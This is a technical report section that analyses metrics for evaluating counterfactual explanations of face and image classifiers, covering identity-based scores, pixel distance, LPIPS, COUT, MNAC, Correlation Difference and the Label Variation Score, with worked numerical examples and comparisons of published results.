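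The score also depends on who is in the training data. VGGFace2 is 59.3% male, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution of celebrities and public figures limits its ethnic balance. Peña and colleagues cite earlier findings that face recognition accuracy can vary with ethnicity because of imbalances in the training data.

Such differences would make FS uneven across groups. Suppose that random pairs of people have an average similarity of 0.20 in a group that the network distinguishes well, and 0.40 in a group that it distinguishes badly. An edit whose similarity falls halfway from 1 to the average for random pairs scores 0.60 in the first group and 0.70 in the second. The same damage to a person's identity thus lowers FS less in the second group, and more edits that change the person's identity would pass the FVA threshold. The average of 0.265 for random pairs on CelebA-HQ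 could hide such a gap. Reporting the average separately for each group would reveal it.

### When the decision depends on identity

FVA and FS assume that a good explanation preserves the person's identity. This is reasonable for a smile detector that relies on the mouth, but wrong for a detector that relies on gender or face shape, because an edit must then change these traits to show what the decision depends on.

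Singla and colleagues trained one smile classifier on data in which every smiling person was male, and another on data balanced by gender. They then used a separate gender classifier to compare each portrait with its edit.

| Share of edits that changed the apparent gender | Target: smiling | Target: not smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on biased data | 12% | 35% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 7% | 8% |

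The edits for the biased classifier changed gender more often, which helps an engineer find the bias, but they would probably also have a lower FVA. An editing program with a strong penalty for changing identity would score better but might hide the bias. However, some of the changes in gender may come from the generator rather than the classifier, since Singla and colleagues note that a generator trained on biased data reproduces the bias.

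The high cheekbones that ACE's edits revealed pose a similar problem. Cheekbones are part of a face's structure, so a verification network is likely to give them more weight than a smile. An edit that raises only the cheekbones would expose the shortcut more clearly than one that adds a broad smile, but it might well have a lower FS. The conflict is greatest for methods such as DiVE, which Rodríguez and colleagues designed to find edits that flip the label by changing attributes other than the one in question. Jeanneret and colleagues warn, in the paper that introduced DiME, that some standard metrics conflict with the search for spurious correlations.

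## Pixel distance, LPIPS and COUT

Pixel distance needs no judge network and works on any image, so it is the simplest measure of how much an edit changes. The ℓ1 distance between an input x and its edit x′ is the sum of the absolute differences between their pixel values. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

ℓ1 = Σᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

ℓ2 = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )

### Proximity and sparsity

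Both distances measure proximity. Sparsity, in pixel terms, is the number of values that change. Two invented edits, with values on a scale from 0 to 1, show how the measures differ:

| | Values changed | Change in each | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint edit | 1,600 | 0.01 | 16 | 0.4 |
| Strong edit | 20 | 0.8 | 16 | 3.6 |

The two edits are equally close to the input in ℓ1 distance. In ℓ2 distance, the faint edit is nine times closer, because squaring makes small differences almost negligible. By the number of changed pixels, the strong edit is 80 times sparser.

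Farid and colleagues penalise ℓ1 distance during the search to get sparse changes. If the classifier's score is roughly linear, an ℓ1 penalty limits the change to the values that affect the score most, whereas an ℓ2 penalty spreads it over all of them. However, finished edits with the same ℓ1 distance can change different numbers of values. Counting the changed values directly doesn't help for most current methods, because a generative model that redraws the image alters nearly every value slightly. On faces, researchers can count changed attributes instead.

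### Why noise beats a smile

In the same 128 × 128 colour portrait, shifting all 49,152 values by one grey level gives an ℓ1 distance of 193 and an ℓ2 distance of 0.87. A visible smile that changes a region of 40 × 20 pixels, or 2,400 values, by 0.2 per value gives an ℓ1 distance of 480 and an ℓ2 distance of 9.8. The smile changes fewer values, but the invisible shift is 2.5 times closer to the input by ℓ1 and 11 times closer by ℓ2.

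Pixel distance is most misleading for methods that minimise it, such as CEM. In *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations*, Khorram and Li (2022) compare methods on MNIST by ℓ1 distance divided by the number of values. CEM had the lowest distance, 0.016, against 0.072 for their own method, C3LT. Yet Khorram and Li describe CEM's edits as mostly adversarial and hardly perceptible, and only 47% of them reached the target class. The PGD attack, which makes large changes, had the highest distance, 0.229.

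When Chowdhury and colleagues trained Mirror-CFE's generator with an ℓ1 penalty on the difference between the input and the edited image, the generator learned to add imperceptible noise that changed the predicted class. They replaced the penalty with one that ties distances between images to distances between their feature vectors.

Pixel distance can also count changes that have nothing to do with the explanation. On ImageNet, Farid and colleagues compared LDCE, their own method, with DVCE and with SVCE, which limits how far the pixels may move:

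| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVCE | 5,038 | 25 | 22.4 |
| DVCE | 6,453 | 24 | 23.9 |
| LDCE, guided by class labels | 12,375 | 42 | 14.0 |

LDCE edits a compressed version of the image, and a decoder then fills in the fine detail. Farid and colleagues attribute the high distances to this detail. This is plausible, but it also excuses their own method's worst result. They could have tested it by measuring the distance between each input and its unedited reconstruction. The order of SVCE and DVCE reverses between the two columns, though SVCE was used to explain a different, adversarially robust classifier.

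### LPIPS

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images by their activations in a pretrained network instead of by their pixels. Despite its name, it is a distance, so a lower value means the images are more alike. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). They collected human judgements of image similarity and found that network features matched these judgements much better than older formulas did, even when the network was trained without labels.

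Both images pass through the network, which produces a grid of feature vectors at each of several layers. *AEROBLADE* (2024), which uses LPIPS to detect generated images, takes five layers of the VGG16 network. *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) gives the formula as

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σ_l (1 / (H_l W_l)) · Σ_{h,w} ‖ w_l ⊙ (F_{l,h,w}(x) − F_{l,h,w}(x′)) ‖²

F_{l,h,w} is the normalised feature vector at row h and column w of layer l, whose grid has H_l rows and W_l columns. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each feature by its weight in w_l, which Zhang and colleagues fitted to the human judgements. Suppose a layer has four positions and two features with weights 1 and 0.5. At one position the vector changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), and the others stay the same. The weighted differences have sizes 0.2 and 0.1, their squares sum to 0.05, and the average over the four positions is 0.0125.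 LPIPS is the sum of these averages over all layers.

The LPIPS score depends on the network and its weights. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) notes that LPIPS has several configurations, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same configuration.

Researchers also disagree about which criterion LPIPS measures. Zaher and colleagues list it under closeness, while Chowdhury and colleagues use it to measure sparsity, which they define as little change in an abstract feature space. Under the definitions in this report, LPIPS measures proximity, because one large feature change and many small ones can give the same score.

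R-LPIPS, like R-FID, takes its features from a network trained to resist adversarial noise. These are the results of Zaher and colleagues for the AFHQ animal faces:

| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | LPIPS | R-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| VSGD | 1.31 | 1.49 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| RSGD | 0.85 | 1.32 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| RSGD-C | 0.93 | 1.45 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| PCG | 0.79 | 1.14 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

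REVISE has the best ℓ2 distance despite its apparently adversarial edits, but it ranks fourth on LPIPS. It ranks third on R-LPIPS, just ahead of RSGD, so the robust version does not single out the adversarial method. In principle, R-LPIPS should even give better scores to faint noise, as R-FID would if it were computed against the inputs.

REVISE's edits may not be faint, however. In another test on the same dataset, Zaher and colleagues turned each cat into a dog fifteen times, starting from different dogs. The two most dissimilar results for each cat were 0.17 apart in LPIPS on average, and the mean distance between results was 21% of that between random dogs. Since the mean distance between results cannot exceed the largest, two random dogs are on average at most about 0.17 / 0.21, or 0.81, apart. REVISE's edits are 0.85 from their inputs, which is at least as far as random dogs are from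 each other. This distance may reflect visible damage, including reconstruction errors, rather than adversarial noise.

### COUT step by step

None of these distances depends on the explained classifier. Khorram and Li wanted a score that does, and adapted a test for saliency maps that deletes pixels and tracks the probability of the original class. Their version, Counterfactual Transition (COUT), introduces the edit into the input piece by piece and tracks both classes:

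1. Compute the absolute difference between x and x′ at each pixel and rescale the differences to run from 0 to 1. The result is the change mask.
2. Sort the pixels by their mask values, largest first, and divide them into T batches.
3. Start from x⁽⁰⁾ = x. At each step, copy the next batch of pixels from x′, until x⁽ᵀ⁾ = x′.
4. Record the probabilities that f gives to the original class y and the target class y′ at every stage.
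5. Compute the area under each of the two curves and subtract.

For a class k, the area under the perturbation curve (AUPC) is

AUPC_k = (1/T) · Σₜ ½ [ p(k | x⁽ᵗ⁾) + p(k | x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾) ], with t running from 0 to T − 1

COUT = AUPC_y′ − AUPC_y

COUT lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better. The published score is the average over all test images. Rescaling the mask does not affect the score, because only the order of the pixels matters.

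Suppose two edits make the serious man smile, and f gives these probabilities of "smiling" over four steps:

| Share of pixels copied | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A, mainly the mouth | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Edit B, the whole portrait | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

For A, the area for "smiling" is (0.40 + 0.80 + 0.925 + 0.95) / 4, or about 0.77. With only two classes, the area for "not smiling" is the remaining 0.23, so COUT is 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54. For B, the areas are 0.39 and 0.61, and COUT is −0.21. Both edits flip the label with the same final confidence, so a negative score does not mean that an edit failed. An unedited copy would have a COUT of 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, even though it would get the best possible score on pixel distance and LPIPS.

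COUT also depends on the number of steps, T. If the target probability jumps from 0 to 1 with the first batch, COUT is 1 − 1/T, because the first interval counts only half. This is the highest possible score for a flip from 0 to 1, and it equals 0.75 with four steps and 0.99 with a hundred.

### What COUT gains from the classifier

For the smile detector that responds only to a tag in the corner of the picture, an edit that adds the tag flips the label with the first batch and gets a high COUT. If the edit also changes the background more strongly than the corner, the background pixels come first and the label flips later, so COUT falls. An edit that only raises the mouth never flips the label and scores close to −1. Pixel distance counts changes to the tag, the background and the mouth in the same way.

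But the order depends on how much each pixel changes, not on how much that change affects f. If a faint tag determines f's output and the edit also redraws the hair, the tag's pixels come last.

COUT depends on f, so it is also vulnerable to adversarial edits. In the linear example with 49,152 values, noise of one grey level has a COUT of about −0.03 when the number of steps is large. Noise of two grey levels is still invisible, but it crosses the boundary after about a quarter of the pixels have been changed and scores 0.45. The stronger attack therefore appears sparser, although it changes just as many pixels.

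Khorram and Li's results include such an attack:

| | Valid, MNIST | COUT, MNIST | Valid, Fashion-MNIST | COUT, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3LT | 99.9% | 0.948 | 100% | 0.906 |
| ExpGAN | 99.7% | 0.927 | 99.8% | 0.858 |
| PGD attack | 99.8% | 0.471 | 100% | 0.251 |
| CEM | 46.9% | −0.253 | 62.0% | −0.080 |
| CVE | 23.1% | −0.557 | 14.5% | −0.363 |

Unlike the share of valid edits, COUT separates the attack from C3LT, but it still gives the attack a much higher score than CEM and CVE. One figure for the attack on Fashion-MNIST is doubtful, because the two areas, 0.732 and 0.481, add up to 1.21, and the probabilities of two classes cannot add up to more than 1.

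CEM and CVE probably score so low mainly because many of their edits fail. Failed edits may also affect the ImageNet results of Farid and colleagues. For zebra and sorrel, the ℓ1 variant of ACE flipped 47% of the images and scored a COUT of −0.45, while the ℓ2 variant flipped 81% and scored −0.25. If these averages include failed edits, and each failure scores −0.9, the successful edits average about 0.06 for ℓ1 and −0.10 for ℓ2, so ℓ1 scores higher than ℓ2 when only successful edits are counted.

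A higher COUT does not always mean that fewer pixels changed. On CelebA-HQ "smile", DiME has a COUT of 0.650 and the ℓ1 variant of ACE has 0.550, even though DiME redraws the whole portrait and ACE does not. DiME also scores higher on "age", with 0.562 against 0.398. DiME may push f further past the boundary, as the stronger noise does.

### Partly edited images

Even when x and x′ both look real, the intermediate images usually do not. In a smile edit, the pixels that change most may be the bright teeth and the dark line between the lips, so the first batch would put patches of teeth on a closed mouth. The training data contains no such images, and f's output may reflect the odd patches more than the smile.

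Edits that have to change a large area are the most prone to this problem. LDCE flipped 88% of the images for zebra and sorrel, yet its COUT was −0.06. f may have predicted the original class until most of the coat had changed, in which case the large edit was necessary. Its predictions may also have varied erratically on half-striped animals. The average score cannot distinguish these two explanations, but the individual curves and the images at each step could help.

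### Three later descriptions of COUT

Farid and colleagues follow the original procedure, with the same mask, order and areas. Their scores can be compared with those of Khorram and Li if the classifier, test images and number of steps also match.

Jeanneret and colleagues describe COUT in one sentence, as the probability of the target class over several linear interpolations between input and edit. Taken literally, this is a different score, because every pixel moves towards its final value at the same time, with no mask or order. With a linear classifier, a change to twenty pixels and a change to the whole image would produce the same curve if they started and ended at the same probabilities. The score would measure how early the label flips but not how sparse the change is. The sentence cites Khorram and Li and may only be a loose summary of their procedure.

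Zaher and colleagues deliberately redefine COUT. They argue that pixel curves can look favourable even when an edit exploits adversarial directions, and they use the classifier's internal features instead:

COUT = Δs / (‖Δh‖ + ε)

Δs is the rise in the raw score for the target class, Δh is the change in the feature vector just before the output layer, and ε is a tiny constant. If the raw score rises by 4 while the feature vector moves a distance of 10, COUT is 0.4.

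In an ordinary classifier, the output layer computes the raw score as a weighted sum of these features. This makes Δs = w · Δh, where w is the weight vector of the target class, and apart from ε the formula reduces to

COUT = ‖w‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between Δh and w. The size of the change cancels out, so an edit that moves the features twice as far in the same direction has the same score. Adversarial noise that moves them exactly along w would have the highest score possible. Zaher and colleagues leave robustness to separate scores.

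| Description | Stages between input and edit | Range | Unedited copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khorram and Li; Farid and colleagues | Pixels copied in order of change | −1 to 1 | Close to −1 if f is confident |
| Jeanneret and colleagues, taken literally | Blends of the two images | 0 to 1 | Close to 0 if f is confident |
| Zaher and colleagues | None | −‖w‖ to ‖w‖ | 0 |

PCG's COUT of 0.43 on animal faces is therefore comparable only with the other scores in the same experiment, which range from 0.09 for REVISE to 0.25 for RSGD-C. It cannot be compared with C3LT's 0.948 on digits or with the scores for DiME and ACE.

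## Counting changed attributes with MNAC and Correlation Difference

The mean number of attributes changed (MNAC) measures sparsity on face images. It is the average number of labelled attributes, such as "Eyeglasses" or "High Cheekbones", that differ between an input and its edit according to an attribute oracle. Lower values are better.

### How MNAC works

Jeanneret and colleagues use a VGGFace2 network fine-tuned on CelebA as the oracle. For each of CelebA's 40 attributes, it outputs a probability Oₐ(x) that image x has attribute a. An attribute has switched if its probability crosses 0.5 between input and edit:

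MNAC = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₐ 1[ (Oₐ(xᵢ) > 0.5) ≠ (Oₐ(x′ᵢ) > 0.5) ]

Suppose an edit makes the serious man smile, and the oracle gives these probabilities:

| Attribute | Input | Edit | Switched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.06 | 0.95 | Yes |
| High cheekbones | 0.30 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Mouth slightly open | 0.11 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Rosy cheeks | 0.10 | 0.45 | No |

If the other 36 attributes stay on the same side of 0.5, the count for this portrait is 3. A second portrait with one changed attribute would lower the mean to 2.

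DiME's code computes MNAC in *compute_MNAC.py*, which includes only successful edits. ACE's version of the script uses the same formula and also prints the standard deviation, which the published tables leave out. ACE's version loads different oracles for CelebA and CelebA-HQ, so MNAC values from the two datasets are not directly comparable.

Both scripts add up all the oracle's outputs, including the target attribute. A successful smile edit therefore normally adds 1 for "Smiling" itself, and an MNAC below 1 is a warning sign. The ℓ1 variant of ACE has an MNAC of 1.56 for "smile" on CelebA-HQ, which suggests that its edits switch only about 0.56 other attributes on average. The count can be 0 even when f changes its prediction. This happens if adversarial noise flips f without affecting the oracle, which gives the same count as an unedited copy. It may also happen if f had mistaken a smiling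 man for a serious one, since the oracle may detect a smile both before and after the edit.

The MNAC measurement comes from DiVE, although STEEX is sometimes credited with it too. In 2021, Rodríguez and colleagues reported in DiVE the average number of attributes changed per explanation, counted by an oracle based on VGGFace2. They did not call it MNAC, but the abbreviation was in use by the time of STEEX, by Jacob and colleagues, whose code repository lists MNAC among its evaluation scores.

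### Errors of the attribute oracle

Because MNAC uses a hard threshold, a tiny change in probability can count as a full switch. If the oracle gives "Oval Face" a probability of 0.49 before the edit and 0.51 afterwards, MNAC rises by as much as it would if the edit had added a beard. An imperfect reconstruction can easily cause such a shift. With 39 attributes besides the target and a 2% chance of a false switch for each, there would be an average of 0.78 false switches per portrait.

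This is large compared with the differences between methods. For "smile" on CelebA, DiME has an MNAC of 3.72 and DiVE100 has 4.63. The gap of 0.91 corresponds to 2.3 percentage points per attribute, so slightly blurrier reconstructions could explain all of it. Researchers could check this by passing portraits through each generative model without guidance from f and counting the attributes that switch.

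Oracle errors that affect both images equally don't change the count. If the oracle wrongly detects lipstick in both the input and the edit, it doesn't register a change in that attribute. Errors that the edit introduces or removes can distort the count, and these can arise because an edited image may differ from the photographs the oracle was trained on.

Rodríguez and colleagues compared their oracle's answers with people's. They chose 160 portraits, four for each attribute, with oracle confidences of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. They edited the portraits with five methods and asked 20 people whether the attribute that f classifies was present in each successful edit. The correlation between the human answers and the oracle's ranged from 0.17 to 0.37, depending on the method. These correlations are weak, though the researchers stress that they are statistically significant. If people and oracle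 both answered "yes" half the time, correlations of 0.17 and 0.37 would mean agreement on 58.5% and 68.5% of the images, where guessing gives 50%. The portraits may have been harder than usual, since half of them had confidences close to the threshold. Accuracy also depends on the attribute. In another experiment, they trained an oracle on the same pretrained network to recognise gender, and it made no errors.

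The oracle may also fail to separate attributes that usually occur together. Rodríguez and colleagues chose VGGFace2 because a network trained on far more data for a different task is less likely to share f's biases. Fine-tuning on CelebA weakens this safeguard, because the oracle then learns from the same labels as f. If most smiling people in CelebA are labelled as having high cheekbones, the oracle can predict "High Cheekbones" partly from the mouth. An edit that changes only the mouth may then change the oracle's predictions for both attributes.

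Finally, the oracle only predicts labelled attributes, so MNAC doesn't count other changes, such as a new background, different lighting or a tag in the corner of the picture. ACE's edits suggested that frowning can make an age classifier switch from "young" to "old", but CelebA has no label for frowning, so a method could add a frown to every portrait without increasing its MNAC.

### When more changes are more informative

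MNAC counts every change beyond the target attribute as a defect, which is reasonable if the attributes are unrelated. But suppose f has learned to detect smiles partly from high cheekbones and rosy cheeks. An edit that changes all three attributes reveals this, but gets a worse score than an edit that hides it by changing only the mouth. Jeanneret and colleagues call MNAC misleading because revealing spurious correlations may raise a method's MNAC.

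The original results for DiVE illustrate the problem. Rodríguez and colleagues explained an age classifier and reported both the number of changed attributes and the share of non-trivial edits. An edit is non-trivial if f changes its decision but the oracle still assigns the portrait to its original age group. PE is the method of Singla and colleagues, and xGEM+ is an older method rebuilt with DiVE's autoencoder. The spectral variant of DiVE divides the latent vector into groups of entries that jointly affect f and searches each group separately.

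| | PE | xGEM+ | DiVE | DiVE, spectral variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes changed | 3.74 | 6.92 | 4.81 | 4.58 |
| Non-trivial edits | 5.1% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 51.1% |

Rodríguez and colleagues write that the spectral variant changes the fewest attributes, but PE has a lower number in their table. PE's edits are the least useful by the paper's own standard, since about 95% of them change the person's apparent age. If the count includes the target attribute, as in the later scripts, PE changes about 3.74 − 0.95 = 2.79 other attributes and the spectral variant about 4.58 − 0.49 = 4.09. The additional changes may be the shortcuts that DiVE was designed to find, or they may be side effects of its generative model.

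MNAC does not distinguish these two cases. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* lists spurious attributes that appear during editing among the unwanted changes, together with colour shifts and distorted shapes, whereas Jeanneret and colleagues want edits to reveal spurious correlations. The two positions are compatible, because a change such as rosy cheeks is informative if f relies on it and a distraction otherwise. The count of changed attributes does not show whether f relies on them.

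### Correlation Difference

Jeanneret and colleagues proposed Correlation Difference (CD) as a remedy. It compares how attributes change together in the edits with how they occur together in the dataset. Let q be the target attribute and a any other attribute, and let Y_q and Y_a be their labels (0 or 1) for a random photograph. The Pearson correlation between them is

c_{q,a} = Cov(Y_q, Y_a) / (σ_q σ_a)

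where Cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. It is 1 if the two labels always agree and 0 if they are unrelated.

An edited image has no labels, but the oracle can estimate how each attribute has changed. To compare these changes with the dataset correlation, Jeanneret and colleagues rewrite the correlation in terms of differences between photographs. If a second, independently drawn photograph has labels Y′_q and Y′_a, the differences are δ_q = Y_q − Y′_q and δ_a = Y_a − Y′_a. Their covariance and variances are twice those of the labels, so the factors of two cancel and the correlation between δ_q and δ_a is still c_{q,a}.

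They then replace the random pair of photographs with an input and its edit. The change in attribute a is Oₐ(x′) − Oₐ(x), where Oₐ now stands for the oracle's yes-or-no decision, so the change is 1, 0 or −1. The correlation between the changes in q and a over all edits made by method M is c^M_{q,a}, and

CD_q = Σₐ |c_{q,a} − c^M_{q,a}|

Lower is better. Using changes instead of the oracle's decisions on the edits alone cancels errors that affect both images, as in MNAC.

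Suppose a method adds a smile to 50 portraits and removes one from 50 others, and the oracle recognises every change. In a share s of both groups, the cheekbones change in the same direction as the smile, and in the rest they stay the same. The average change is 0 for both attributes, the covariance is s, and the variances are 1 for the smile and s for the cheekbones. The correlation is therefore s/√s = √s. The table compares two such methods, using invented dataset correlations and assuming that all other attributes are unrelated to smiling and never change:

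| | Dataset correlation | Method A: share, correlation | Method B: share, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth slightly open | 0.50 | 36%, 0.60 | 36%, 0.60 |
| High cheekbones | 0.70 | 4%, 0.20 | 64%, 0.80 |
| CD | | 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
| MNAC | | 1 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 1.40 | 1 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 2.00 |

Method A has the better MNAC and method B the better CD. No method can get the best possible score on both, because reproducing a dataset correlation of c requires switching the attribute in at least a share c² of the edits. For the two attributes in the table, these minimum shares are 0.25 and 0.49. The target attribute adds 1, so a CD of 0 requires an MNAC of at least 1.74.

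CD also relies on correlations that are undefined when an attribute never changes, because its variance is zero. The table treats such correlations as 0. If a method only adds smiles and never removes them, the change in the target attribute is constant and none of the correlations can be computed.

Replacing random pairs with edits is also inexact, because two random photographs often have the same smile label, whereas a successful edit should always change it. For example, a program could swap each portrait for a random real photograph with the opposite smile label. If smile and the other attribute are each labelled "yes" half the time and their correlation in the dataset is 0.70, the correlation between their changes is 0.70 · √(2 / (1 + 0.70²)), or about 0.81. The program would then add 0.11 to CD for that attribute, even though its outputs are real photographs.

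### MNAC and CD on the same edits

For "smile" on CelebA, DiME's CD is 2.30 and DiVE100's is 2.33. Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that DiME's clear lead in MNAC gives a false impression of superiority. They also plotted the nine attributes most correlated with smiling, including high cheekbones, lipstick and earrings, and judged that the two methods capture these correlations about equally well. (The later ACE paper gives DiVE100's CD as 2.34, without explanation.)

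When Jeanneret and colleagues compared ACE with DiME, MNAC and Correlation Difference (CD) ranked the two methods in the same order on some tasks and in opposite orders on others. Each cell gives MNAC, then CD.

| Task | DiME | ACE ℓ1 | ACE ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | 3.72; 2.30 | 2.94; 1.73 | 2.77; 1.56 |
| CelebA, age | 3.13; 3.27 | 3.20; 2.94 | 2.94; 2.82 |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | 2.63; 1.82 | 1.56; 2.61 | 1.87; 2.21 |
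| CelebA-HQ, age | 2.10; 4.29 | 1.53; 5.40 | 1.92; 4.21 |

On CelebA "smile", both scores rank ACE ℓ2 first and DiME last. On CelebA-HQ "smile", the ranking by CD is the reverse of the ranking by MNAC, probably because ACE ℓ1 switches only about 0.56 attributes per edit besides the smile, too few to reproduce several strong correlations at once. Whether this is a fault depends on the classifier f, since ACE ℓ1 may have left out attributes that f relies on, or DiME may have added attributes that f ignores.

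Sample size also affects CD. CD sums absolute differences, so random errors in the correlations add up instead of cancelling. Even if the true difference were 0 for each of 39 weakly correlated attributes, n edits would give a CD of roughly 39 × 0.8/√n, which is about 0.2 for the roughly 20,000 portraits in a CelebA test and 0.7 for 2,000 portraits from CelebA-HQ. CD values from the two datasets are therefore not comparable, and DiME's lead of 0.03 over DiVE100 is probably too small to be meaningful.

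### The dataset is not the classifier

CD is meant to measure how well an editing method reveals spurious correlations, but it compares the edits with correlations in the dataset, which the explained classifier f may not have learned. Method A from the worked example, which rarely changes the cheekbones, is more faithful than method B if f detects smiles from the mouth alone, but less faithful if f relies heavily on cheekbones. CD is 0.60 for A and 0.20 for B in both cases, because the formula does not contain f.

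An experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues shows that the correlation a classifier learns can differ greatly from the one in its dataset. They trained a smile classifier on portraits in which all the men smiled and none of the women did, and warned that the classifier need not adopt this correlation fully. To measure this, they compared its accuracy on men and on women. A classifier that judged by gender alone would get every smiling man right and every smiling woman wrong, a difference of 1. The measured difference was 0.75 for one class and 0.67 for the other, so the classifier still made some use of the smile, although gender predicted the label perfectly in the training data.

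CD can also improve without any new information about f. ACE's intermediate images have an MNAC of 3.48 and a CD of 3.05 for "smile" on CelebA. Jeanneret and colleagues passed these images through the diffusion model again, using a shortened denoising process. MNAC barely changed, at 3.43, but CD fell to 1.68. They take this as evidence that the generative model captures the dependencies between attributes. If so, a method can get a good CD because its generative model has learned which attributes occur together in CelebA, whatever f has learned. But part of the improvement may come from the extra pass removing artefacts, which could have triggered false switches unrelated to smiling and so weakened the measured correlations.

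The result for "age" is less clear. CD fell from 3.17 to 2.66, but MNAC fell as well, from 3.76 to 3.13.

CD is most useful when there is separate evidence that f relies on the dataset's correlations. Without that evidence, a low CD means the edits resemble the differences between real photographs, so it measures something closer to realism than to faithfulness.

### The Label Variation Score

MNAC and CD both reduce 40 attributes to one number. Hvilshøj and colleagues keep the attributes separate. Their Label Variation Score (LVS) uses one oracle o_l for each label l and measures how far its predicted probabilities move:

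LVS_l = (1/N) · Σᵢ d_JS[ o_l(xᵢ), o_l(x′ᵢ) ]

The Jensen–Shannon divergence d_JS is a distance between two probability distributions. For a yes-or-no attribute whose probability changes from p to p′, it is

d_JS = H((p + p′)/2) − (H(p) + H(p′))/2

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for a change from a certain "no" to a certain "yes".

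LVS has no threshold, so it avoids MNAC's problem with borderline cases. A change from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a full switch in MNAC but adds only 0.0003 to LVS. In the example portrait, the rosy cheeks score rose from 0.10 to 0.45, which adds nothing to MNAC but 0.12 to LVS.

A good explanation should have a high LVS for the target label and a low LVS for unrelated labels. Hvilshøj and colleagues tested this on the makeup task with CelebA-HQ, using the same three methods as for the oracle score. They tracked makeup, two labels they expected to change with it ("lipstick" and "attractive") and two they expected to stay the same ("high cheekbones" and "smiling"). GEN, the method with the most realistic edits, had a larger effect on the first three labels and little effect on the other two. GL had less effect on all the labels. They conclude that GL's edits are highly specific to the classifier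 and resemble adversarial examples, which is consistent with its oracle score of 32.8%.

GL's result also shows that the LVS for an unrelated label is informative only alongside the LVS for the target. An edit that changes no oracle's output has a low LVS for smiling and cheekbones, but also for makeup, the target.

Someone still has to decide which labels should change. Lipstick is part of makeup, so a change there is expected. "Attractive" is harder to classify because it records the CelebA annotators' opinions, and an edit that raises it may reflect either makeup or their taste. Hvilshøj and colleagues see this room for judgement as an advantage, because an unexpected change in a label can help an engineer notice a bias in f. But the change may equally come from the editing method, as with MNAC. They also acknowledge that LVS needs several labels per image and cannot track unlabelled attributes.

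### Sparsity without labels

Bender and colleagues avoid attribute labels by measuring sparsity on the difference between the latent vectors of input and edit. Higher is better. They tested their method, SCE, on a dataset called "square" and switched off its components one at a time:

| Version of SCE | Flip rate | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0% | 95.4 |
| Without the sparsity component | 100.0% | 61.7 |
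| Without the diversity component | 98.0% | 94.0 |
| Without projection onto realistic images | 48.5% | 88.8 |
| Without smoothing of the classifier | 2.0% | 100.0 |

Removing the sparsity component lowers the score by more than 30 points at the same flip rate, so the score responds to what it is meant to measure. But the version with the highest sparsity flips only 2% of the images, and Bender and colleagues exclude it from their ranking.

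A sparse latent change can still alter several attributes, because one entry of the latent vector may control hair colour, age and lighting together. Rodríguez and colleagues tried to reduce this mixing by giving xGEM+ an autoencoder trained to represent separate features in separate entries. The average number of changed attributes fell only from 6.92 to 6.70, which they did not consider a significant effect. They suggest that dividing concepts more finely can even reduce sparsity, presumably because a single visible change then requires changing several entries.

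## Why the criteria conflict and how to compare methods

The smallest change that flips a classifier usually leads away from real images, so validity, realism and minimality conflict. An example with two features shows by how much. Let x₁ be the height of the corners of the mouth and x₂ the strength of a faint pixel pattern that no photograph contains. All real portraits then lie on the line x₂ = 0. The explained classifier labels a portrait "smiling" when the score

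s = x₁ + 3x₂

reaches 1, and the serious man's portrait starts at (0, 0).

The classifier reacts three times as strongly to the pattern as to the mouth, so the shortest route to the boundary runs in the direction (1, 3). It ends at (0.1, 0.3), a distance of 0.32 from the start, but this point lies off the line of real portraits. The nearest realistic flip is (1, 0), at a distance of 1. There are compromises in between. If the edit contains an amount d of the pattern, the mouth has to supply the remaining 1 − 3d:

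| Amount of pattern (d) | Edit | Distance from the input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 |

All four edits reach the boundary, but the distance grows as an edit uses less of the pattern. No editing program can avoid this trade-off, because it comes from the classifier's weights. If the pattern's weight were w instead of 3, the nearest flip would be 1/√(1 + w²) away, which is 0.10 for w = 10. For w = 0, the nearest flip is also realistic and the conflict disappears. The training data do not determine w, because x₂ is 0 in every training image and so any weight gives the same accuracy. Training against adversarial attacks should reduce w and move the nearest flip farther away. This is consistent with the LPIPS values that Väth and colleagues measured, 0.38 for the robust classifier Madry and 0.29 for ConvNeXt.

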